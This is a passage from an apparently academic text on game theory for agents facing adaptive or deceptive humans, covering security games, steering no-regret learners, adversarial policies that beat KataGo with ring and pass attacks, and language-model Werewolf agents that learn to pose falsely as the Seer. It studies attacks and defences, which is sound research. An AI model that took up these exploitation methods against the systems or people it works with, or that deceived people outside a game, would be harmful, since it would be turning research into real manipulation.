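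Azaria (2022) argues in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* that the usual models miss something more basic, which is that people, though irrational in many ways, still have goals and adjust their behaviour to reach them. A model of their past actions that ignores those goals goes out of date once an agent starts to act on it. The agent then chooses the action that looks best if people carry on as before, which leads to what he calls overestimation bias. His example is again a car that stops for pedestrians, this time on a highway. Its predictions of who wants to cross may be accurate until people learn that it stops, and then children may step forward just to make it brake.

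SHARP already includes a limited form of adaptation, in which people return to what has worked for them. A pedestrian who has never crossed a highway has no past success to return to, but she can see that the car would stop and work out that she can cross. SHARP can account for some of this reasoning by drawing on similar cases, provided the designer has described the cases by the right features.

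Azaria suggests several remedies. One is to alternate between building a model of people and deploying the agent that does best against it, which resembles the retraining of credit-scoring rules. Another is to build several models and prepare for the worst of their predictions. A less obvious one is for the agent to give some weight to the person's payoff as well as its own, by maximising

$$\beta\,u(A) + (1-\beta)\,u(H),$$

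where $u(A)$ is the agent's payoff, $u(H)$ the person's, and $\beta$ a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent can make a customer one of two offers. The first gives the agent 10 and the customer 1, and the second gives them 7 and 5. A model of past customers predicts that she will accept either. An agent that looks only at its own payoff makes the first offer. If she has since found another shop that gives her 3, she walks away and the agent gets nothing. With $\beta$ at one half, the agent weights both payoffs equally, so the first offer scores 5.5 and the second 6. The agent makes the second offer, and she accepts. When people depart from a prediction, they usually do so to benefit themselves, so an offer that is already good for them is safer. Azaria says his earlier studies found the approach effective.

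This remedy does not help a ranger facing poachers. In a zero-sum game, the poacher's utility $u(H)$ is $-u(A)$, the negative of the ranger's, so the weighted sum becomes $(2\beta-1)\,u(A)$. For any $\beta$ above one half, this ranks the ranger's options in the same order as before. The remedy works in shops and on roads, where both sides can gain, but a defender against poachers needs another way to protect against a wrong prediction.

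### Trusting the model or limiting the loss

Such a defender can best-respond to her model anyway and improve it as new data arrive, or she can choose a plan that limits her loss if the model is wrong. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, compared the two. Their method, MATCH, doesn't try to predict which mistakes an attacker will make. It assumes that he will probably choose his best target, and requires that if he chooses another, the defender's loss is at most a fixed multiple of his own:

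$$V - U^d_j \;\leq\; \beta\,\big(U^a_* - U^a_j\big) \quad \text{for every other target } j \text{ that is not fully guarded}.$$

$V$ is the payoff that the defender plans for, $U^d_j$ is her payoff if the attacker chooses target $j$, and $U^a_*$ and $U^a_j$ are the attacker's payoffs from his best target and from $j$. The multiple $\beta$ is unrelated to Azaria's. If $\beta$ is 1, an attacker who loses 2 points by choosing a worse target can reduce the defender's payoff to at most 2 points below $V$. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives the same worst-case protection as maximin, and a very large value gives the plan for a perfectly rational attacker.

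Pita and colleagues tested MATCH with $\beta$ set to 1 against a plan that best-responds to the quantal response model. In their game, three guards protected eight gates, and each player saw all the payoffs and probabilities before choosing a gate. They used 100 new sets of payoffs and four from earlier work, and 363 people played 8,823 games. MATCH did significantly better on 42 of the 100 new sets and significantly worse on six, with no clear difference on the other 52.

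Quantal response also described the players' choices poorly. In 83 of the 100 settings, they differed from its predictions by more than chance would explain. With only 25 to 42 people in each setting, a small mismatch would often have gone undetected. Even in the other 17 settings, where the model might have been right, best-responding to it won only three times, and MATCH won twice.

A poor choice of $\lambda$ could have explained the model's losses to MATCH, so Pita and colleagues estimated it again for 15 of the settings MATCH had won. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value estimated in one setting may be useless in another. MATCH still did better in eight of the 15 settings and no worse in the rest. Because MATCH had already won in all 15, these results can't show how often it would win in general, but they do show that a better $\lambda$ wasn't enough for the model to beat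 MATCH in these settings.

According to De Nittis and Trovò, MATCH was the best method until 2013. Subjective utility then replaced the version of quantal response that MATCH had beaten. Kar and colleagues left MATCH out of their five-round contest, so we don't know how MATCH would compare with SHARP against people who learn.

An agent can act on a prediction of its opponent's behavior while trusting it only partly. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) lets the agent set its trust in the prediction, $w$, and the loss it is prepared to risk, $r$. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with probability $w$ and otherwise best-responds. It then chooses the policy with the best average result among those whose worst case is within $r$ of the most it could guarantee.

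The owner of the two doors could use this method. He can guarantee an average loss of 10/3, but his records say that nine intruders in ten try A. Starting from two thirds, each percentage point that he adds to the time spent guarding A saves 0.085 if the records still hold, and costs 0.05 if intruders have learned to use B. The change is worthwhile if

$$0.085\,w > 0.05\,(1-w),$$

or if $w$ is above about 37%. Without a limit on his loss, he would then leave B completely open. If he accepts a worst case only half a point above the guarantee, the guard stands at A about 77% of the time. His average loss is 2.5 if the records hold and 3.8 if every intruder uses B, compared with 0.5 and 5 for the plan that trusts the records completely.

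Damer and Gini also let $w$ and $r$ change with experience, which brings back some of the danger. One simulated opponent played without adapting for 50 rounds, then best-responded to what it had seen. Those good rounds had made the agent confident in its prediction and given it a large allowance for risk, so it was slow to react. Damer and Gini tested the method only on simulated opponents, but a bank that relaxes its checks after a quiet year is in the same position. An owner who fixes $r$ in advance avoids this but earns less from intruders who never learn.

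A defender can also learn which schedules work without assuming any formula for people's mistakes. Żychowski and Mańdziuk note that there is no consensus on which formula fits people best, and trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff directly from her schedule. It learned from 5,000 past examples for each game, all with simulated attackers. Few defenders have that much data on real attackers; Srepok, for example, has 155 records of poaching.

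### A poacher who does something else

All these models predict choices among listed targets. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a simulation based on elephant movements in Cameroon, the poacher chooses one of 23 places by a softened best response of the same kind as quantal response. The probabilities of those 23 choices add up to 100%, which leaves none for any other action, such as bribing a ranger to reveal that night's route. Refitting $\lambda$ or the weights can't add that action, and MATCH doesn't help either, because it limits losses only on the listed targets.

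Like the list of features in the Kenyan experiment, a list of places covers some tricks that the designer hasn't thought of, because every trap is in some square of the map. A model that predicts squares can keep working when poachers invent a new kind of trap, as long as they use it in the same places and rangers can still find it. If the new trap is harder to see, rangers will record fewer traps in the squares where poachers use it, and a model trained on those records will send them elsewhere.

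## Agents that keep learning and people who steer what they learn

Poachers who switch to a better-hidden trap mislead the rangers' model unintentionally, but other people may mislead an agent on purpose. A designer who can't list people's next moves may want an agent that learns from every encounter, so that it adapts as fast as they do without waiting to be retrained. But people can work out how an agent learns, just as they can work out a fixed rule, and then act so that it learns what they want it to.

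### A learner that loses every round

In one version of the game *matching pennies*, a person hides a coin in her left or right hand and the agent guesses which. The agent wins the round if it guesses correctly, and otherwise she wins. An agent that guesses left or right with equal probability wins half the rounds on average, whatever she does.

Suppose instead that the agent learns. It predicts that she will keep using each hand as often as she has so far, so it guesses the hand she has used more, or left if the counts are equal. Game theorists call this method *fictitious play*. In the first round she uses her right hand and wins. The agent has now seen one right and no lefts, so it guesses right, and she wins with her left. The counts are equal again, and she starts over. By alternating hands she wins all 100 rounds, although she has used each hand 50 times.

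Faster learning can't help, because the agent already updates after every round and she uses those updates to predict its next guess. Breaking ties at random helps somewhat, but she still wins 75 rounds in 100 on average, because she can predict the guess with certainty in every second round and wins half of the rest.

People do find such weaknesses. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) reviews three earlier studies in which people played against forms of fictitious play. In the first, from 1967, people earned substantially more than equilibrium play would have guaranteed them, and still more when the program used only the last five rounds. In the most recent, people could generally exploit programs that played the equilibrium mix in one round out of five and followed their usual method in the rest.

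### What no-regret learning guarantees

After 100 rounds against the alternating player, the agent has won nothing, while guessing left every time would have won 50. The difference is its *regret*, which compares the agent's total with what its best single action would have earned against the same moves:

$$\text{Reg}(T) = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the person's move in round $t$, $b_t$ is the agent's, and $u$ is the agent's payoff. A *no-regret* method makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the other player does.

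*Multiplicative weights*, a well-known method of this kind, favours actions with a good record but keeps some randomness. If the person has used her left hand $L$ times and her right hand $R$ times, the agent guesses left with probability

$$\frac{e^{\eta L}}{e^{\eta L}+e^{\eta R}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a suitable $\eta$, its expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T \ln 2 / 2}$, which is about 6 for 100 rounds and 59 for 10,000. One of the two hands would have been the right guess at least half the time, so on average the person can win no more than about 56 rounds in 100, or 5,059 in 10,000.

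She can still gain a little by alternating, because the agent leans slightly towards the hand she has just used. At the same learning rates, she wins about 53 rounds if they play 100, and 5,029 if they play 10,000. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, prove that errors in the agent's records don't always protect it from a player who knows its update rule. In zero-sum games, such a player's extra winnings can still grow with the square root of the number of rounds, under certain conditions on the game and the errors.

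When people's possible actions are open-ended, no-regret learning has the advantage that the designer doesn't have to list them. The agent needs only a list of its own actions and some way to learn what each one earns. But regret compares the agent's results only with what those actions would have earned. In the building with two doors, the owner loses 8 when an intruder talks his way in, wherever the guard stands. If this happens every night, the guard has zero regret despite the losses.

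### Steering a learner that has no regret

In a zero-sum game, a limit on the agent's regret also limits what the other player can gain. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, use the game below to prove that this is not always true in other games. The 0.02 replaces a small number that depends on the agent's method. Each cell gives the person's payoff and then the agent's.

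| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Middle | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person plays Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Person plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose first that the person commits to a fixed mix of Top and Bottom and the agent best-responds. If she plays Bottom more than half the time, the agent plays Middle and she loses 2 a round. If she plays it half the time or less, no column gives her more than 0 on average. The most she can get as a leader, her *Stackelberg value*, is therefore 0.

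She does much better by changing her behaviour halfway. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the agent always picks the action with the best total so far. She plays Top for 500 rounds, and the agent plays Left, which gives her nothing. By then Left would have earned the agent 10 in total, Right 0 and Middle −500. She then switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 a round, so its total drops to Right's after ten rounds. Middle gains 1 a round, but it needs all 500 remaining rounds to catch up. The agent therefore plays Right for about 490 rounds, each worth 2 to her, and she finishes with about 980.

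The agent also finishes with no regret, because it earned 0 overall and would have earned no more by playing Middle in every round or Right in every round. Yet Middle would have earned it 490 in the rounds when it played Right. The agent didn't choose Middle in those rounds, even though it was the best reply, because Middle had done badly in the first half.

Multiplicative weights and several other popular methods are *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total is well behind. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against all of them, with an average gain approaching 1 per round.

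Some learners can resist this steering. An agent's *swap regret* is how much more it could have earned by picking, for each action separately, the best replacement in all the rounds when it used that action. In the example, swapping Right for Middle gains 490, so the agent's swap regret is at least 490. Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero, nobody can earn more than their Stackelberg value per round in the long run. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner if the payoffs always add up to a constant or the agent has only two actions. Designers can use a standard technique to convert a no-regret method into one with no swap regret.

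This limit may still leave people with a large advantage. Under mild conditions, a person can get very close to her Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by committing to the right mix of actions and waiting for the agent to respond. In the lending examples, the bank led by announcing a cut-off, and the applicants responded. If the bank instead adjusts to what applicants do, applicants who can keep up a pattern for long enough become the leaders.

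Finding the best way to steer a learner can be very hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that, if a famous conjecture in computer science is true, no fast method can come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best plan in every game. This holds for mean-based learners in general-sum games, even if the player knows the learner's rule and can randomise. In zero-sum games, fast methods can get close to the best plan. But the hardness result concerns the worst cases, and a person needs only a profitable plan, which can be as simple as the single-switch plan in the table.

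Someone steering a learning agent also needs to know the agent's payoffs, or experiment until she can guess them. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers an agent that accepts a limited amount of regret in order to counter such experiments.

### Acting as somebody else

An agent that tries to learn what its opponent wants can be deceived in another way. The owner of the two doors still loses 10 from a theft through A and 5 from one through B, but the thief now values what is behind A at 1 and what is behind B at 4. If the guard stands at A with probability $p$, the thief expects $1-p$ from A and $4p$ from B, so he prefers B when $p$ is above 20%.

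An owner who knew this would keep the guard at A slightly more than 20% of the time and at B the rest of the time. The thief would still try B, and the owner would lose about 1 a night. If the owner knows nothing about the thief, the lowest loss they can guarantee is 10/3.

The owner can find the thief's switching point by varying the schedule and watching which door he tries. But the thief can act as if he values A almost twice as much as B, and switch to B when the guard is at A just short of two thirds of the time, instead of at 20%. The owner then keeps the guard at A about two thirds of the time. The thief takes B and expects 2.7 a night instead of 0.8, while the owner loses 10/3, the same as without learning. Gan and colleagues studied this way of deceiving a learning defender in 2019.

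The thief loses something by keeping up the act while the owner is still learning. On a night when the guard is at A half the time, the thief has to try A, which is worth 0.5 to him, instead of B, which would be worth 2. He loses 1.5 on such a night and gains about 1.9 on each night after the learning ends, so a long trial period makes deception less attractive.

The owner can also decide in advance how to use what the trials show. Suppose there are only two kinds of thief, this one and one who really does value A twice as much as B. If a thief appears to be the second kind, the owner keeps the guard at A 65% of the time. A thief who really is the second kind then prefers A, and the owner loses 3.5 a night to him, slightly more than 10/3. If the first thief pretends to be the second kind, he must also try A, which is worth only 0.35 to him, or try B and reveal that he is pretending. He does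 better by behaving naturally and taking his 0.8, and the owner then loses only 1 to him.

This defence adds more to the owner's losses as the list of possible thieves grows. A thief who switches at 60% may be real or an impostor, and treating him with the same suspicion raises the owner's loss from 3 to 4 if he is real. The defence also protects only against imitations of thieves on the list.

### Misleading one's own agent

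People may even gain by deceiving an agent that works for them. An advertiser, for example, tells a bidding agent what a click is worth to her, and the agent learns how to bid against other advertisers' agents. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that she can often do better by misstating what a click is worth, even though the agent pursues whatever goal she gives it.

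In one of their examples, two firms make the same product, and each uses a no-regret agent to set its output. The price is 12 minus the total output, and each unit costs 6 to make. The agents' average outputs settle at the equilibrium for the costs the firms report to them.

| Costs reported | Output | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 2 and 2 | 8 | 4 and 4 |
| 4.5 and 6 | 3 and 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 and 2.25 |
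| 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 and 2.4 | 7.2 | 2.88 and 2.88 |

The first owner gains by telling her agent that items cost only 4.5. This false report commits her agent to an aggressive policy. Her agent produces too much, which by itself would lower her profit, but the rival's agent learns to produce less, which more than makes up for the loss. If both owners try this, they both end up reporting 4.8 and are worse off than if they had reported their true costs.

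Kolumbus and Nisan also describe a companion study of auctions. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders who act for themselves do best to bid honestly, but those who bid through learning agents have reason to mislead their agents. When the winner pays her own bid, the result reverses, and users prefer to tell their agents the truth. Giving bidders agents may therefore remove the incentive for honesty that a designer expects from a second-price auction. These results assume that users can foresee how the agents will respond to one another, which few advertisers could do without help or a lot of trial and error.

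### Machines that adapt while people play

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested people against three kinds of adaptive machine, with 20 participants for each. Participants moved a mouse or a finger to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their own position and on a hidden number chosen by the machine. The machine had its own quantity to minimize, which was neither the bar's height nor its opposite.

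In the first experiment, the machine kept adjusting its number to reduce its cost, at one of seven speeds. Play ended near the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed and, at the fastest, near the result the person would have chosen as leader, which was better for her. She didn't need to understand the machine to get this result, because when it reacts almost instantly, the bar's height at each position she tries already reflects its reaction, and she only has to find the shortest bar.

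Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, found the same shift with people recruited online. They tested five adaptation speeds in 25-second trials, with 30 participants for each version of the game. People did better as the machine adapted faster, while the machine's own cost stayed about the same, so letting a person lead need not hurt the agent. In one version, participants also saw a coloured map of what nearby positions would cost if the machine stayed still. The map moved play back towards the Nash equilibrium, probably because it encouraged people to pick the best position at that moment and ignore how the machine would react.

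In the second experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine estimated how each person responded and chose its best policy given that estimate. This again favoured the person and left the machine worse off. The third machine tried two slightly different ways of reacting to the person, compared how well each met its own objective, and moved towards the better one.

An invented example shows why this is so effective. Suppose that a person choosing $h$ has the cost $(h-4)^2 + m^2$, and that the machine always sets $m = kh$. Her best choice is then

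$$h = \frac{4}{1+k^2}.$$

If $k$ is 0, she chooses 4 and her cost is 0. If $k$ is 1, she chooses 2 and her cost is 8. A machine designed to bring both numbers to 2 can do so by raising $k$ in small steps and keeping each change that lowers its own cost. It doesn't need to know her cost formula, and she makes no mistake at any step.

In the experiment, this method led people to the outcome that was best for the machine and worse for them. By the end, the machine's costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible, though a test with 20 people can miss small differences. The first machine had adjusted its action under a fixed rule, so the person could lead. The third changed the rule itself between trials, and the person adapted to it. This suggests that an agent should change its policy more slowly than people respond to it, although the evidence comes from short games played with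 a mouse or touchscreen by people who weren't trying to outwit anyone.

### When people fail to exploit a learner

In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021), 194 students each tried to beat one of eight programs over 300 rounds. Each program looked for one kind of pattern in the student's moves, used it to predict the next move, and played whatever would beat that move. The students were told nothing about their opponent's identity or method.

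The two simplest programs each kept only three counts. One recorded how often the student repeated a move, changed to the move that beats it, or changed to the move that loses to it. Students beat both programs, finishing ahead in 39 of 47 games. Against three programs that each kept nine counts, students beat one and roughly drew with the other two. The three most complex programs all beat the students. Each kept 27 counts, such as how often a student played each move after each combination of two earlier moves. The strongest program won about 50 more rounds than it lost, on average.

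All eight programs were predictable learners, much like the agent in matching pennies. Someone who knew the method and kept the same counts could have predicted the program's move whenever one count was higher than the others. A student who rolled a die for every move would have broken even on average. Most students neither exploited the complex programs' method nor protected themselves from it.

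In their own experiments, described in an earlier report with the same title, Shachat and Swarthout (2002) found little exploitation on either side. Two people played each other for 23 rounds, and then the experimenters secretly replaced each person's opponent with a learning program. The programs, whose methods were fitted to earlier human play, changed their play slowly and chose partly at random. In most of the situations tested, people played no differently against a program than against a person, and they didn't take advantage of it. The programs responded to uneven play by the humans in the right direction, but too weakly to profit. In four of six comparisons, the programs earned about as much as a person in the same role, and in the other two they earned less.

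### How far the laboratory is from the theory

The theory assumes that the player knows the payoffs and the agent's method. The students in the rock-paper-scissors study had to work out the method from the program's moves, and most succeeded only when it was simple. In the Kenyan phone experiment, seeing the rule's weights made a large difference to participants. To test the effect of knowing the method directly, researchers could give half the players a description of the learning program and a calculator that applies it, then compare them with the other half. Outside the laboratory, only one person has to work out the method if she can then publish it.

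The number of rounds also matters, but extra rounds help less than one might expect. Over 100 rounds against multiplicative weights, the alternating player gains about 3 wins, while luck typically changes her total by 5. Over 10,000 rounds she gains 29, and luck changes the total by 50. Both grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so she can never clearly tell from her winnings that the trick works. Against fictitious play she would know within ten rounds. This may be why people beat the transparent learners but did nothing special against the cautious ones. In the game from Deng and colleagues, the obstacle is the wait rather than luck. She has to play 500 rounds before the plan gains her anything, and someone who is only experimenting would probably give up first.

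The students played for course credit, while the fraudster with 30 SIM cards took $30,000. Someone who stands to gain that much can pay for record-keeping, software and hired help, which would remove much of the disadvantage the students had against a program with 27 counts.

Laboratory players also had only a few moves, and each played against her own learner. A deployed agent often learns from thousands of people at once, so one customer in 10,000 who behaves oddly barely changes its totals. That protects the agent from a lone manipulator, but not from someone who opens hundreds of accounts or persuades other customers to join in. People outside the laboratory can also stop dealing with an agent that steers them, which participants in the third experiment by Chasnov and colleagues couldn't do within the game.

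## Training against generated opponents

An agent that learns from the people it deals with can't learn about a trick until somebody has used it. To find tricks earlier, a designer can build artificial opponents that search for ways to beat the agent, then train the agent against whatever they find. A bank could test a new credit score against thousands of simulated applicants before any real applicant sees it. But the simulation may not allow a trick that real people can use, and even if it does, the search may miss it.

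### Growing a game from one move

McMahan and others introduced the *double oracle* algorithm in 2003. It finds an equilibrium of a large game without solving the whole game at once. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, and each player has one. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) sets out the steps:

1. Give each player a short list of moves, perhaps only one.
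2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the small game that uses only the listed moves.
3. For each player, find the best response to the other's equilibrium strategy.
4. Add these responses to the lists and return to step 2. Stop when neither player has a new one to add.

The search in step 3 covers every move in the full game, including those not yet on the lists. In rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting from rock alone, the algorithm runs like this:

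| Round | Moves on both lists | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing does better |

When the lists stop growing, the solution of the small game also solves the full one. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) calls this the key result. It holds because nobody can gain by switching in an equilibrium, and step 3 has just checked every possible switch. According to *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), the algorithm must add every move in the worst case, as it did here, but in many games it stops early.

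Now suppose that people know a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. If the search in step 3 can produce only rock, paper and scissors, the algorithm stops after three rounds as before and returns its mix as unbeatable. But a person who always plays the well gains an average of 1/3 of a point per game against that mix, if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. More computing time won't reveal this, because the search never tries the well.

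If somebody adds the well to the moves the search can try, the algorithm picks it in the next round. In the new equilibrium, players choose paper, scissors and well one third of the time each and never choose rock. Unless somebody adds the well, the search can't find it, just as a search over the building's two doors would never have found the intruder who talks to the guard.

#### Learned opponents

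In most games of interest, nobody can calculate an exact best response. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, which replaces the calculation with learning. In PSRO, the lists contain whole policies instead of single moves. For a loan applicant, one policy might be to phone a card company, apply, and try another after a refusal.

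PSRO starts with a policy that acts at random. It then trains a new policy by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that bring reward, against opponents drawn from the current equilibrium mix. It simulates games between the new policy and all the others and records the average results in a table. It then solves the table for a new equilibrium mix and trains another policy against it. Twenty policies on each side make 400 pairings, and each pairing requires enough games to average out luck.

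The stopping rule is less reliable when responses are learned. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that the training needs a lot of data and may not find a good response in a complex task. If the new policy fails to beat the old mix, there may be no better response, or the training may have been too short. The 2017 paper adds that a policy trained this way can't generalise to situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches. A bank's agent trained only against competent simulated applicants may therefore handle a strange application badly.

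A simpler method is *self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that self-play searches for the most robust solutions rather than all the ways to beat a given opponent. Some designers therefore add variety by hand. The poker program in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against a league of strong players, a set of deliberately flawed ones and its own past versions. Its training assumes the flawed players never adapt, so it prepares the program for people with bad habits but not for people who drop those habits once the program starts to exploit them.

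### How a weak player beat the best Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. Self-play produced programs far stronger than any human. One, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo, a free program trained in a similar way, beat ELF OpenGo and continued to improve. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It plays better with more search, which researchers measure in positions visited per move.

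Gleave and others showed in 2020 that a program, called an *adversarial policy*, could learn to beat simulated humanoid robots by making them perform badly, without being good at the game. But those robots played worse than humans, so their weakness could have reflected a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested whether great skill would protect a program. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could test how KataGo's network reacted to any position, but it had no access to the network's weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass.

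The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

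A new adversary, trained against the repaired program, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired version playing without search. Against the ordinary version, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 72% when it searched ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

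The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs.

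#### Testing the repairs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with a ring attack under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. The old adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the retrained networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued and grown. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The third was a new Go program that used a *vision transformer* instead of the usual kind of neural network, in case the usual kind caused the weakness. They then tested each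 defended program against new or retrained adversaries.

| Program under attack | Type of attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
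| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attacks all use rings, which differ in size and shape in ways a human defender would hardly notice.

The rows show that all three defences failed against an attacker who could adapt, but they do not rank the defences, because the programs searched to different depths. The defences still had some value. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096, and *Beyond the Board* reports that the new attacks took more training to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. Repairing a program against one fixed attack also took relatively little computation. In the nine-round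 defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Tests of language models' safeguards have had a similar outcome. Tseng and colleagues list language models among the systems that still failed badly in 2024 on inputs designed to defeat them.

Training against KataGo's blind spots was still under way in 2025, according to its *Extra Networks* page, and training with new transformer models was going well in September 2026, according to its project log. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also had the ring problem, so the change of network alone is no reason to expect the problem to disappear. Someone would have to train a fresh adversary against the current networks to find out whether they still have it.

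#### A complete list that play never covered

The well beat the double oracle algorithm because the search couldn't produce it. The ring attack on KataGo, by contrast, uses only legal moves that KataGo could have made itself. A Go player has at most 362 choices on any turn, counting the pass, but Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and self-play visits those that two strong and similar players tend to reach. Tseng and colleagues think that self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, because a program has little reason to explore when its opponent has the same strength and reasons the same way. Large rings seldom arose in KataGo's games, so it had little practice in judging them. A designer working with a finite action set can state what full coverage would mean, but she can't assume that training has achieved it.

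An opponent can also remove some of an agent's available actions. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained agents by self-play, mostly on small poker games, and then let an adversary choose which of their actions to remove. The adversary's choices were 2.2 times as effective as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531 states. Further training did not bring the agents back to their old level. Similarly, a fraudster could keep a bank's investigators busy with false alarms so that nobody is free to check his application manually.

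### Opponents who talk

Free conversation has no list of moves for an oracle to search. Xu and colleagues' Werewolf agents, which sort text into a finite set as described earlier, build such a list and then extend it. In their version of this party game, two of the seven players are secretly Werewolves. The others are a Seer, who can check one player's role each night; a Doctor, who can protect one player each night; and three ordinary Villagers. Each night the Werewolves kill somebody, and each day the survivors talk and vote to remove a suspect.

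Xu and colleagues first had a language model play 1,000 games against itself. Whenever a player had to speak, the model wrote three strategically different statements and used one at random. Software converted every statement into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped statements with similar numbers. In the first round of training, it sorted Werewolf statements into three groups and each other role's statements into two.

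Xu and colleagues then used the groups as moves in a small game. An algorithm called *counterfactual regret minimisation* played the game repeatedly, shifting towards the moves it would have gained most by playing. They trained the language model to prefer statements from the better groups, had the retrained model play again, sorted its new statements into one more group per role, and solved the larger game. They did three rounds in all. As they note, the procedure resembles PSRO, but its growing list contains kinds of statement instead of whole policies.

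The statements did become more cunning. In the first round, one group of Werewolves gave away their own role. By the end that group was gone, and the Werewolves had learned to pose as the Seer and report invented findings, or to defend a partner by casting suspicion on others.

Xu and colleagues measured progress by having each version play 100 games against the final one. The three successive versions won 54%, 63% and 73% of their games as Werewolves, and 18%, 23% and 27% on the village side. The trend is encouraging, but the margins of error are around ten percentage points. In a comparison with four other designs, the final agent had the highest overall win rate, at 50%. That figure was guaranteed, because the agent was playing itself and every win for one side was a loss for the other. The runner-up won 47%, and a gap of three points could easily be luck. An agent that chose from 13 hand-written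 actions, such as "claim to be a Seer", won 44%.

All the opponents in these tests were language models. They played only by text, and each player spoke once a day in a fixed order. Nobody trained a new adversary against the final agent, which is the kind of test that exposed KataGo's weaknesses. The training can also find only tactics that the language model tends to produce when asked for something different. A person who claims that the vote has already happened, or who agrees with a friend before the game to trust each other, may be using a tactic that the model never produces.

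### Simulated taxpayers and cheats

Other researchers generate opponents to test rules that apply to many people. When a government sets a tax, taxpayers respond to it and to one another, so the same tax can lead to several stable outcomes.

Suppose two merchants trade with each other and each owes a tax of 5. The tax office compares their records and fines a merchant 20 if she hides a sale that the other reported. If both report, neither gains by hiding, and the office collects 10. If both hide, their records match, so neither is fined and the office collects nothing. Neither gains by reporting alone, because she would pay 5 without avoiding any fine. A designer whose simulated merchants happen to settle on reporting will think the rule is excellent. A flat fee of 3 per merchant would collect 6 whether they settled on reporting or hiding.

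Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, train a policy against the worst of these outcomes:

$$\max_{x_0} \; \min_{\mathbf{x} \in X(x_0)} \; u_0(x_0, \mathbf{x}).$$

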